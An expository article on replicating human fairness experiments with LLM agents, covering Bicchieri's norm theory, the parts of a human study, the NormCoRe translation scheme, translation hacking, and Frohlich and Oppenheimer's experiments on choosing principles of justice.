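# Replicating human fairness experiments with LLM agents

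## What a fairness experiment consists of, and what an LLM agent is

Fairness experiments are laboratory or survey studies of how people divide money, goods or burdens, and how they react when someone else divides them unfairly. A participant might split ten dollars with a stranger, give up part of her pay to punish a person who kept too much, or debate with four others which principle should determine everyone's income. Since 2022, researchers have rerun such studies, replacing the human participants with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In this setting, an LLM agent is a language model given a role, instructions and often a memory so that it can stand in for a participant. An agent study is an experiment whose participants are LLM agents, and the results of the original study with people are its human baseline.

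The earliest studies simulated one respondent at a time. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) proposed "Turing Experiments", in which a model has to reproduce a whole sample of participants from a known study, rather than pass for one person as in Alan Turing's original test. They reran four classic experiments, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. Three gave results similar to those with people. The fourth, a test of general knowledge, did not, because most of the participants simulated by newer models knew the exact melting point of aluminium. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) named the simulated subject *homo silicus*, after the *homo economicus* of economic theory. Their first draft used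 GPT-3, and a February 2026 revision uses dozens of newer models. Researchers also began to simulate groups. In 2023 Park and colleagues put agents with memories into a shared simulated environment. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), these agents planned and coordinated without any game-theoretic scaffolding. By 2026 researchers were placing agents on networks to play repeated social dilemmas, as in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026). In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) set out a four-layer scheme for translating a human study into an agent study and tried it on groups deliberating about justice.

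### Fairness norms

A fairness norm is a shared rule about how to divide benefits and burdens, which people expect one another to follow. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri analyzes such rules in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She distinguishes between what people do, what they expect others to do, and what they believe ought to be done.

Bicchieri defines social norms for types of situation in which people's interests partly clash but everyone could gain. A rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of the population knows that the rule exists and applies to that type of situation, and also has a conditional preference to conform to it. Each of these people prefers to conform provided she believes that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think she ought to conform, and may perhaps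 punish her if she does not (a normative expectation). *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes empirical expectations as first-order beliefs, about what others will do, and normative expectations as second-order beliefs, about what ought to be done.

A norm can therefore exist while nobody visibly obeys it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. An observer would have recorded no reciprocity, yet hiding the repairs makes sense only if a norm of reciprocity was in force. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth, by contrast, but this is not a social norm because they would do it whatever their neighbours did or thought.

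The conditional preference also distinguishes norm-following from kindness. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Bicchieri compares a benevolent player with a norm follower. Both rank mutual cooperation first and mutual defection second. They differ only in how they rank the two outcomes where one player cooperates and the other defects, since the benevolent player would rather be cheated than cheat and the norm follower may prefer the reverse. Both therefore cooperate with a partner they expect to cooperate and defect against one they expect to defect, so an experimenter who records only their moves cannot tell them apart.

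For this reason, some studies manipulate expectations directly. Bicchieri and Xiao (2008) changed what dictators expected in the dictator game, where one person alone decides how to split a sum, and observed what they then chose. The same caution applies to agents. If a language model returns an even split, we still don't know whether anything like a conditional preference lies behind it.

### The parts of a study with people

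Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, reviewed more than 50 papers on human-subject studies and divided a study into five parts: materials, participants, procedure, response and analysis. For fairness experiments, it is useful to list payment and consent separately, because each has its own role.

Recruitment determines which population the results can describe. In 1986 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians whether a hardware store acted fairly when it raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, and about 82% called it unfair or very unfair. The original paper reports little about the respondents except that they came from Toronto and Vancouver and included roughly as many men as women. Horton and colleagues therefore had to guess which political leanings matched the original sample when they reran the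 question with LLM agents of different leanings.

Consent protects participants because they learn what taking part involves and can leave. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s drew criticism partly because he deceived his subjects and did not clearly tell them they could withdraw. When Aher and colleagues simulated Milgram's procedure, they knew of no law or review-board policy that forbade mistreating a simulated subject. Instructions serve the experiment by presenting everyone with the same decision.

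A comprehension check then tests whether participants have understood that decision, so that researchers can treat a strange answer as a preference rather than a misreading. Economists recently disagreed over whether participants in one study had understood their task. Ryan Oprea reported in 2024 that people misjudge risk-free sums in the same pattern as lotteries. Banki and colleagues replied that the participants had misunderstood the instructions and thought they were facing lotteries.

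Participants can be paid in two ways. A flat fee compensates them for their time, like the $40 that Liu and colleagues paid each of 12 researchers for a session of about 70 minutes. Fairness experiments usually add money that depends on the choices made, so that being generous costs participants money. Economists have long trusted such choices more than what people say they would do.

Interaction covers who meets whom, what each person sees and who may speak when. It matters because people adjust to one another. In one well-known guessing game, participants learn the group's result after every round and adjust their later guesses in response. Elicitation is how researchers obtain a judgment from a participant, whether as a choice, a ranking, a rating or free text. Kahneman's team used a four-point rating from "very unfair" to "completely fair", while Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in a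 2002 study, had people choose between two allocations of money. Analysis turns the answers into a finding, typically by comparing groups that were given different versions of the task.

### The makeup of an LLM agent

Every agent runs on a foundation model, a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers to make it better at following instructions. The experimenter chooses a model and normally leaves it unaltered. The model's training text contains much of published social science, often including the experiment being replicated.

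Everything else is added from outside. A system prompt, which is text placed before each exchange, gives standing instructions such as the rules of the game. The persona is the part of the prompt that tells the agent who it is. For the snow-shovel question, Horton and colleagues used personas ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". For dictator games, they used motives, such as "You only care about fairness between players", and the agents did almost exactly as instructed. That is useful for building a simulation, but an equal split by an agent told to care about equality is little evidence of the model's own tendencies.

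A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless a program sends the earlier text back to it. An agent's memory is this stored text. In the software that Liu and colleagues built, each agent has a private memory of what it has seen and answered, and a researcher can question an agent without adding the exchange to that memory. Leaving out memory allows experiments that would fail with people. Horton and colleagues asked each agent four versions of one budget question, each naming a different option as the status quo. Human participants would probably have noticed the manipulation.

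Temperature controls how much chance enters the answer. The model gives each possible next word i a score zᵢ, and the program draws a word with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the model accepts an offer with probability 90% and rejects it with probability 10%. At T = 2 the odds flatten to 75 and 25, and at T = 0.5 they sharpen to about 99 and 1. At zero the program always takes the likeliest word.

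The last component is the output format, the form an answer must take so that a computer can read it. Aher and colleagues ended their ultimatum-game prompt mid-sentence, where the responder "decides to", and recorded the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". They adjusted the wording until the two probabilities added up to nearly 1, meaning that the model rarely produced anything else. They looked at which answer it favoured only after settling the wording, to avoid choosing wording that gave the desired result. When several agents take part, another program, the orchestration, controls when each agent speaks, what it sees and when the exchange ends.

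### Repeated runs and samples of people

An experimenter who runs the same prompt 100 times at a temperature above zero gets 100 draws from a single probability distribution, fixed by the model and the prompt. The answers of 100 people vary partly by chance on the day and partly because people have different histories and lasting differences. Identical agents vary only by chance. More runs measure their distribution more precisely but add no new participants, so a tiny margin of error after 10,000 runs doesn't show whether another model, or a human population, would answer the same way.

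In practice, an LLM's repeated answers often vary very little. Horton and colleagues collected 100 answers from GPT-4, at temperature 1, for every combination of six political personas and four shovel prices. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were the same. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that people's responses were 20 to 300 times as variable as agents'. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked each model to state how responses would be distributed across the options, because repeated answers were too concentrated to show a useful distribution. The simulated populations in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* reproduced the overall course of cooperation, but individual behaviour often varied less than it did among real participants.

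Researchers try to restore the missing differences by varying the prompt. Aher and colleagues combined 500 surnames with "Mr." and "Ms." and ran the ultimatum game on 10,000 pairs of names. Each pair's responses were somewhat consistent, as they would be for stable individuals. A pair likely to accept $2 out of $10 was also likely to accept $3. But simulated men accepted $2 from women about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted it from men about 20% of the time, and human studies of gender in this game have produced conflicting results. The variation in such a sample comes from the model's associations with names, which may or may not match differences between real people.

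Horton and colleagues chose the proportions of self-interested, fairness-minded and total-maximizing agents that best matched people's choices in one set of games, then tested the same mixture on a different set. The mean squared error on the second set was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for agents without personas. This improvement depends on having relevant human results to begin with.

### Surrogate and comparative use

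How much this matters depends on what the agents are for. In surrogate use, researchers run agents to learn about people. Horton and colleagues take this approach, treating the model as a tool for piloting studies and exploring ideas about human behavior, with human data still needed to confirm the results. In comparative use, researchers run agents to learn about the agents themselves, and compare their results with human ones. Wu and colleagues did this with 258 experiments and 50 models, generating the human task and the model's prompt from the same specification. They measured fit by the squared correlation (R²) between average human and average model answers. On text experiments, the best model reached 0.59, compared with 0.93 between one half of the human data and the other.

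The same mismatch between agents and people can be a failure in surrogate use and a finding in comparative use. In one of Charness and Rabin's dictator games, 52% of people chose 400 for each player over an alternative with a larger total. Across six such games, Horton and colleagues found that models without personas departed clearly from the human pattern. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger total, and Llama 3 70B towards the dictator's own payoff. An economist who wants to predict human choices has to discard or recalibrate these agents, but a company about to let one of the models divide things for its customers has learned which way it leans. Deck and colleagues accordingly describe divergence from people as "an informative signal", while *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) calls for checking every hypothesis and every model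 against human data before agents stand in for people.

Comparative use has a requirement of its own, however. A difference is informative about the agents only if they faced the same problem as the people did, and an agent study has to rebuild each part of that problem from different material. The nearest counterparts are these:

| Part of the human study | Nearest counterpart in an agent study |
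|---|---|
| Recruitment | Choice of foundation model and personas |
| Consent | No established counterpart |
| Instructions | System prompt and task prompts |
| Comprehension check | Test questions to the agent, or none |
| Payment | A payoff or bank balance stated in the prompt |
| Interaction | Orchestration |
| Participants' own recall | Stored text that the program sends back |
| Elicitation | Question wording and output format |
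| Analysis | The same statistics, with runs or agent groups as the units |

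## A scheme for translating a human study layer by layer

If groups of agents agree on a fair division more often than groups of people did, the cause could be the model, the personas, the rules of discussion or the imaginary money. A researcher who chose all of these for convenience cannot tell which. Deck and colleagues designed NormCoRe so that researchers can trace such causes. A researcher goes through the human study one layer at a time, picks a counterpart for each feature, and records the choice and the reason for it. Deck and colleagues call this replication by translation. A direct replication, which repeats an experiment with as few changes as possible, is not an option because agents replace the people.

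### Four layers, four analogies

| Layer | In the human study | In the agent study | Name of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Living individual | Foundation model | Cognitive |
| Subject | Human subject | LLM agent | Ontological |
| Group | Human group | Multi-agent system | Interactional |
| Intervention | What the experimenter does to participants | Workflow in which the agents act | Interventional |

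People arrive at a laboratory with knowledge and experience that the experimenter did not give them. A foundation model likewise has patterns from its training that the experimenter cannot change while the study runs. In both cases, this background limits which judgments are possible. The cognitive analogy goes no further, and Deck and colleagues explicitly decline to equate a person with a model.

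At the subject layer, the researcher turns a model into an agent by adding a persona, a memory, and some means of reading the situation and acting on it. The analogy between agent and human participant is "ontological" because it concerns what kind of thing takes part. Under this analogy, the agent can do a participant's job in the experiment, which is to form and revise judgments, but it need not have human agency.

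At the group layer, human conversation corresponds to orchestration, in which a program passes messages between agents. People in a group persuade one another, defer to one another and pick up how the discussion works. Agents influence one another only through these messages, so conventions that people follow without stating them, such as letting everyone speak, have to become written rules.

At the intervention layer, researchers translate the task's framing, incentives and timing into a sequence of prompts, roles and actions. How they build this workflow can shift the agents' judgments, so they have to justify and report the design they chose.

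The human side of the scheme comes from the Common Rule, the US regulation that protects research participants. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information "through intervention or interaction" or obtains or uses identifiable private information. Deck and colleagues matched these terms with the components of an existing model of multi-agent AI: foundation model, perception and action, orchestration, and workflow.

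NormCoRe describes the regulation's structure as nested, but this description fits only loosely. "Living individual" is part of the definition of a human subject, not a level beneath it. Intervention and interaction are alternative ways of obtaining information, and neither contains the other. In the regulation, interaction means contact between investigator and subject. NormCoRe adds contact among the subjects, which matters most in a group experiment. Private information in the regulation includes, for example, a medical record that someone expects to stay confidential, while NormCoRe uses the term for any information a study has about its participants. Regulators wrote these definitions to decide which research needs oversight, so they are convenient labels but not evidence that an experiment divides naturally into these four layers.

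### The four steps

For every feature, the researcher chooses between two kinds of translation. Literal translation carries the feature over unchanged. In the experiment that Deck and colleagues replicated, participants saw tables of possible incomes, and the agents received the same figures as text. Explicitation turns something that people leave implicit into a stated rule or setting. For example, the human participants remembered what had happened, but the agents needed a memory with a fixed character limit, which they updated themselves.

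In that experiment, by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups of five students chose a principle for distributing income before knowing which income class they would fall into. The experiment also illustrates the four steps of the method.

1. *Identify the constructs and components.* The construct, meaning the thing the study sets out to measure, was people's preference among four principles of justice, both individually and as a group. The components included the information about incomes, a random draw that determined each person's pay, and a discussion leading to a binding choice.
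2. *Instantiate the layers.* The researcher finds a counterpart for each component. Cash became a bank balance in the prompt, and spoken instructions became structured text.
3. *Give reasons.* The researcher labels each choice as literal translation or explicitation and defends it. Agents took turns to speak, for instance, because they cannot talk at the same time and because equal turns keep a fast model from dominating a slow one. A second label, from an existing typology of replications, indicates how the version departs from the original.
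4. *Test sensitivity.* The researcher changes choices at particular layers and checks whether the result survives. Deck and colleagues varied the foundation model at the individual layer and the language at the subject layer, and both affected which principles the groups agreed on.

The appendix to their paper applies this procedure to 27 features of the experiment. They put two in the individual layer, five in the subject layer, three in the group layer and 17 in the intervention layer. They report outcome comparisons only for the individual and subject layers, so the choices for the other 20 features have a stated reason but no comparable test.

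### Translation hacking and the experimenter's influence

A researcher with so many choices can keep adjusting them until the agents behave as she hoped. Deck and colleagues call this translation hacking. It resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until one gives a statistically significant result. If each of the 27 features had only two acceptable settings, there would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million, versions of the experiment.

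Far fewer choices can still change the result a lot. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used answers from 85 people to two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.26. Cummins then simulated the same respondents in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic detail in the prompt, and whether the questions arrived together or separately. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One configuration of GPT-3.5 gave 0.24, close to the human figure, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

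Choosing the configuration that best fits human data does not reliably solve the problem. Cummins split the respondents in half and found the best configuration for one half, which gave a correlation of 0.169 when the human correlation was 0.165. On the other half, the same configuration gave −0.02 when the human correlation was 0.357. The small sample was partly responsible, since the human correlation itself differed so much between the halves. The same exercise worked better in a reanalysis of a published study with 500 respondents, where the chosen configuration's agreement with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Even there, agreement across all usable configurations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. These were simulated survey respondents who never interacted, so the figures may not apply to groups of agents, where a researcher faces a different set of choices.

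Cummins recommends deciding on the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success before generating any data, and then showing how the result varies across all the plausible configurations. The sensitivity test in NormCoRe shows some of this variation, but none of the four steps requires the researcher to commit to her choices in advance. She could try 20 personas, keep the one that gives the result she likes best, and write a sensible justification for it afterwards.

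Experimenters also influence results without meaning to. In a laboratory, a tone of voice or a pause can hint at the expected answer. Deck and colleagues treat this as an "unknown influence" outside the four layers, because it is not part of any planned intervention. In an agent study, it enters through the interface between researcher and agents, including the wording of prompts. Deck and colleagues want researchers to acknowledge it so that nobody credits the agents with a pattern the researcher introduced, though they accept that doing so does not remove the influence.

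An audit of 576 simulated social experiments, reported in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), suggests that the problem is common. In about half of them, the prompts contained constraints that determined the outcome in advance. In one study of fake news, for example, researchers told agents to show confirmation bias and then examined how their beliefs converged. The auditors also gave six recent models the instructions from each experiment and asked them to infer its purpose, which they did correctly 65.2% of the time. A study failed this test if at least half of the models recognized its purpose. Every study of ultimatum and dictator games that the auditors could assess failed, while about 71% of group deliberation studies passed. A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not behave differently as a result, but experimenters hide the hypothesis from human participants to avoid that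 risk.

*The PIMMUR Principles* provides a checklist that a study's design can fail, while NormCoRe mainly requires disclosure. A study could therefore complete all four NormCoRe steps and still fail the PIMMUR checklist, for example if it told its agents to care about equality and then reported that they did.

### Writing the study as a program

Software that implements a documented choice may not match the document. HumanStudyProgram, the framework behind the software by Liu and colleagues, uses the program itself as the record of the study. It keeps the five parts described earlier (materials, participants, procedure, response and analysis), and the procedure interacts with participants through only two operations. With Show, the program gives participants something to read, and with Ask, it puts a question to them and collects what they reply. Ordinary Python code does everything else,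 such as assigning people to conditions, counting rounds and calculating payoffs.

In the trust game, for example, an investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. The program calls Ask for the investor, multiplies the answer by three, calls Ask for the trustee with both amounts in the question, and stores the two decisions. This sequence doesn't depend on which model plays either role, so a researcher can change the model or persona without changing the study. In NormCoRe's terms, the software separates the individual and subject layers from the group and intervention layers.

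A free discussion is harder to express this way. The programmer has to write a loop that prompts one agent to speak and shows its statement to the others. This requires deciding who speaks when, which the original experimenters may never have done.

Each agent's memory is on by default, which repeated games need because players respond to earlier rounds. A researcher can keep a question and its answer out of memory by calling Ask with "remember=False". The agent still uses everything already stored when it answers. In a repeated sharing game, a researcher could ask after every round what would have been fair without drawing the agent's attention to fairness in the next round. Human participants would remember the question, so an agent study that uses this setting departs from the human procedure even if the instructions are identical.

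Liu and colleagues also built a tool that drafts these programs. A language model reads a published paper and its supplements, fills in the five parts with links to the relevant passages, and flags missing or contradictory details. One test case was a 1995 study in which participants estimated quantities after seeing a high or a low number. The tool could not read several of those numbers in a scanned PDF, so it left them blank for the researcher to enter instead of inventing values.

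For the evaluation, 12 social scientists each brought a study they knew well, in some cases their own. The tool flagged 98 issues, between 4 and 15 per study. After an automated stage of 10 to 30 minutes, the reviewers typically needed about 20 minutes to work through the issues and approve the result. All 12 ended up with a program they could run with agents. In one case, the tool caught a mismatch between the rating scale in a paper's method section and the scale used in the experiment.

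Reviewers gave a median rating of 6 on a seven-point scale for how well the reconstruction matched the study, with a low of 4, and all rated the tool's value for research at 6 or 7. Two found the amount of information demanding to review, and two had difficulty configuring the agents. The 98 issues are those the tool detected, so the count would not include errors that both the tool and the reviewer missed. The review did not test whether the agents answered as people had, and the reviewers stressed that simulated results cannot replace human evidence. The framework handles only studies that work as text, which suits most fairness games but excludes experiments that depend on physical action or bodily measurements.

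### Where the layers give way

NormCoRe has no layer for elicitation, whereas HumanStudyProgram has a separate part for responses. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students ranked the principles four times and rated their confidence, and those answers are the study's individual results. Yet the 27 features listed by Deck and colleagues include neither the ranking question nor the confidence scale. Both could go under intervention, since the Common Rule's definition includes procedures for gathering information (its example is drawing blood), but that layer would then contain both what the experimenter manipulates and how she measures the effect. A change in the agents' judgments would be hard to tell from a reaction to the form of the question. How much this matters will differ between studies. In Cummins's 252 simulations, asking questions together or separately reliably affected only one of five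 measures of fit with the human data.

Some of the layer assignments also look arbitrary. NormCoRe places speaking in turns at the group layer but treats the order of the turns as part of the intervention. It places an agent's own memory at the subject layer but treats the shared record of the discussion as part of the intervention, although in both cases the program puts stored text into a prompt. These choices affect how results are explained, because NormCoRe uses the layers for that purpose. If a different speaking order led groups to choose a different principle, the scheme would attribute the effect to the intervention, while most social scientists would attribute it to group interaction.

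The two kinds of translation have similar problems. Deck and colleagues label only three of the 27 choices literal: the income tables, the replacement of a laboratory by a computing environment, and the replacement of students by LLM agents. That last substitution is what made a translation scheme necessary. Explicitation includes three deletions. The agents took no comprehension test, could not question the experimenter and could not propose a principle of their own. None of these deletions makes an unstated assumption explicit, so a separate category for omissions would describe them better.

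The reasons for the deletions also vary in quality. Deck and colleagues barred new principles because none had emerged among the human groups, which is fair evidence that the ban changed little. They dropped the comprehension test because they thought the prompt design already ensured comprehension, but the students had careful instructions too and still needed the test. Both reasons satisfy the third step equally well, because documentation lets readers see weak choices but does not rule them out.

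This gap is serious for researchers who want to learn about people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that a good match in one setting cannot rule out systematic error in another. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. In their view, claims about people need statistical calibration, which uses human answers to measure and correct the models' errors, even when researchers have carefully documented how they built the agents.

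Deck and colleagues reply that they do not aim to establish equivalence. They judge a replication by "explanatory alignment, not behavioral identity", meaning that it succeeds if the researcher can explain where agents and people agree and where they differ. This reply is reasonable when the replication is used for comparison.

Explaining a difference is also demanding. The move from people to agents changes all 27 features at once. A sensitivity test varies one feature among the agents, which shows how their results depend on it but not how much it contributed to the gap with people. Even if a different model brings the rate of agreement down to the human level, the fixed turns may still have caused part of the original gap. The layers also affect one another. As Deck and colleagues point out, a "university student" persona in Spanish or Mandarin runs on models trained on very different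 amounts of text in those languages, so an apparent effect of language may be an effect of the model's training. They acknowledge that their tests show that design choices matter but reveal little about the mechanism.

Another group of people could help separate some of these causes. They would follow the agents' version of the procedure, with fixed turns, no questions to the experimenter, no comprehension test and imaginary money. If their decisions moved closer to those of the agents, the altered procedure would account for that part of the difference. Deck and colleagues mention hybrid replications, which translate one component and hold another constant, as possible later research.

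## The human experiment on choosing principles of justice

The experiment that Deck and colleagues translated began as an attempt to settle a philosophical dispute in the laboratory. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi asked which income distribution rational, self-interested people would choose for their society if they didn't know which share would be theirs. He argued that they would maximize average utility, a measure of how much good people get from what they have. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about society but not their own talents, tastes or social position. He concluded that they would unanimously adopt the difference principle, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible.

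Both men were reasoning about imaginary people, so Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) gave the choice to real people in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*. The project grew to 98 sessions at four universities (Manitoba, Maryland, Florida State and Warsaw), which Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) describe in full in *Choosing Justice*. They argue that what people would agree to under given conditions is an empirical question. They also hold, though it doesn't follow from the first claim, that a principle accepted unanimously under roughly impartial conditions has a claim to be a valid principle of justice.

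### The procedure

Five students from university classes sat at separate desks, each with a booklet that described four principles:

- *Maximum floor*: make the lowest income as high as possible. This stands for Rawls's difference principle.
- *Maximum average*: make the average income as high as possible. This stands for Harsanyi's view.
- *Floor constraint*: make the average as high as possible once everyone is guaranteed a stated minimum.
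- *Range constraint*: make the average as high as possible while keeping the gap between the highest and lowest incomes within a stated limit.

After reading these short descriptions, the students ranked the principles and rated how sure they were on a five-point scale. They then worked through an example and took a test that asked them to pick the income distribution that best satisfied each principle. Anyone who failed took a second version, and nobody could continue without passing. After passing, the students ranked the principles again.

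Next, the students made four individual choices for money. Each time, they saw a table of four income distributions and chose a principle, specifying a dollar amount if the principle included a constraint. A student's principle determined which distribution applied to her, and she drew a slip from a bag to find out which of its five income classes she belonged to. She received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also listed what she would have earned under the other principles. In the first situation, a student who drew the lowest class earned $1.30 if she had chosen the maximum floor but 60 cents if she had chosen the maximum average. Students saw the average income of each distribution, but not how many people belonged to each class, so they could not work out their odds. After the four choices, the students ranked the principles a third time.

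The group then had to choose one principle for everybody. The experimenters warned that the stakes were much higher and that the distributions might not resemble the earlier ones. They did not reveal how many distributions there were or what they contained. Discussion had to last at least five minutes and averaged about 25. Students could propose their own principles, as long as these did not name individuals and could always be used to select a distribution. All five students had to agree to end the discussion, first aloud and then by secret ballot. They then voted secretly between pairs of principles, and a principle won only if it had unanimous support against every rival.

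After a failed vote, a group could go back to discussion. If it gave up or ran out of time, the experimenters drew a distribution at random from the whole set. Whether or not the group agreed, chance decided each student's income class. Agreement therefore gave a group some control over the shape of the distribution, but no bonus. Students ranked the principles for the fourth time in a closing questionnaire.

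### Four principles applied to one table

The example in the booklet had these incomes, in dollars a year:

| Income class | Share of population | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 32,000 | 28,000 | 31,000 | 21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | 27,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | 24,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | 19,000 |
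| Medium low | 25% | 13,000 | 17,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Low | 10% | 12,000 | 13,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 |
| **Average** | | 20,750 | 19,150 | 19,850 | 18,050 |
| **Range** | | 20,000 | 15,000 | 17,000 | 6,000 |

The average weights each income by the share of people who receive it. For distribution 1 this gives

0.05 × 32,000 + 0.10 × 27,000 + 0.50 × 24,000 + 0.25 × 13,000 + 0.10 × 12,000 = 20,750.

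The maximum average therefore selects distribution 1, and the maximum floor selects distribution 4, where the poorest receive $15,000. A floor constraint of $13,000 rules out distribution 1, and distribution 3 has the highest average of the remaining three. A range constraint of $15,000 leaves distributions 2 and 4, and distribution 2 has the higher average, so with these constraints each principle selects a different distribution.

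However, a vote for a floor constraint can fall almost anywhere between Harsanyi's position and Rawls's, depending on the amount. If a group lowers its floor to $12,000, the constraint selects distribution 1, as the maximum average does. If it raises the floor to $15,000, only distribution 4 qualifies, which is also the result under the maximum floor. In the group stage, a group that demanded an unattainable floor got the distribution with the highest floor available.

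### What the groups chose

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 (about 78%) picked a floor constraint, ten the maximum average, seven a range constraint and one the maximum floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that both theorists predicted wrongly. In the discussions, students wanted a safety net but worried that a high one would weaken the incentive to work and take too much from those who had earned more. One student liked the floor constraint because "you're not going to walk away empty" and you can still earn more by working harder.

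This verdict is premature for Harsanyi, because his principle concerns utility and the booklet offered average income. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so someone who takes this into account may give up some average income for a safer distribution. Suppose a person's utility from an income of x is −1/x, so that when her income doubles, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to her. Given the odds in the table, she would value distribution 3 as highly as a certain $19,100 and distribution 1 as highly as a certain $18,600. She would maximize her expected utility by choosing distribution 3, which is also what a group with a $13,000 floor would choose.

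Roger Howe and John Roemer derived a floor constraint from moderate risk aversion in 1981. Frohlich and Oppenheimer doubt that risk aversion explains their results, because they found no link between students' choices and their attitudes to risk. However, they measured those attitudes with two questions about the price of a lottery ticket, which is a rough way to rule out the explanation.

Groups reached unanimity more easily than the small incentive might suggest. Of the 83 groups that needed it, only seven failed, all in Warsaw. In North America, groups had to talk for at least five minutes, but the Warsaw experimenters misapplied this rule and stopped the discussion after five minutes to call a vote. They also paid the students after the first deadlock instead of letting them resume. More than a third of the Warsaw groups failed under these conditions.

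Every North American group reached agreement, and these groups provide the only evidence about discussion without a time limit. Frohlich and Oppenheimer write that all 76 groups without a time limit agreed, but that count includes the Warsaw groups that agreed within their five-minute limit.

The Warsaw sessions are also the best-known replication of the study. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) reported them separately in *Principles of Distributive Justice* and likewise found that most groups agreed on a floor constraint and that individuals ranked Rawls's principle lowest. The 81 groups in *Choosing Justice* already include the Polish ones.

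The level of the floor varied far more than the choice of principle. The mean floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities and about $19,700 in Warsaw. Among groups that named an amount, floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. Groups whose members favoured redistribution more set higher floors, and this attitude alone accounted for 44% of the variation. Rawls had rejected such mixed principles partly because he could not see how people behind a veil of ignorance would agree on an amount. The members of each group did agree on one, but the amounts differed widely between groups. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept this variation as a result of bargaining and claim general validity only for the principle.

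### Private rankings before and after discussion

The repeated rankings help show how much the discussion contributed. At the start, when they had read only the short descriptions, 57% of 414 students ranked the floor constraint first. Another 20% preferred the maximum average, 13% a range constraint and 10% the maximum floor. If these students had formed groups of five at random, about 63% of the groups would have had a majority for the floor constraint. Much of the support in the 78% of groups that eventually chose it was therefore predictable from the initial rankings.

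Frohlich and Oppenheimer recognized that they might have merely surveyed existing opinions. They reply that 29% of students changed their first choice before the discussion and 23% changed it between then and the ranking after the vote, when 70% put the floor constraint first. In ten other groups, the experimenters imposed a floor constraint without discussion, and the number of students who ranked it first stayed at 25 out of 50. This comparison is good evidence that deliberation made a difference. But deliberation moved people towards an option that was already well ahead, so the experiment does not show that it would lead a group to the floor constraint from any starting point.

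In 56 of the 76 groups that voted unanimously, at least one member privately ranked another principle first. A replication that records only the final vote would miss these compromises.

### Changing the stakes, the wording and the source of income

Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the design to see whether their result depended on it. In the "high stakes" version, the tables for the individual choices had lower floors and higher top incomes. In the "losses" version, students received a $40 credit before the group stage and chose a principle for distributing deductions from it. The experimenters expected both changes to draw attention to the worst outcome and so make students more likely to choose the maximum floor. A third version removed every mention of justice. In a fourth, students had to earn the income that the group's principle would redistribute.

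| Version | Groups | Floor constraint | Maximum average | Range constraint | Maximum floor | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stakes, gains | 34 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Ordinary stakes, losses | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High stakes, gains | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High stakes, losses | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earned income | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

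Groups chose the floor constraint most often in every version. None of the 22 groups facing losses chose the maximum floor. Six of them chose the maximum average, compared with only one group under ordinary conditions. The universities did not all run the same versions, so this difference may have come from the students rather than the losses, but either way it doesn't support Rawls.

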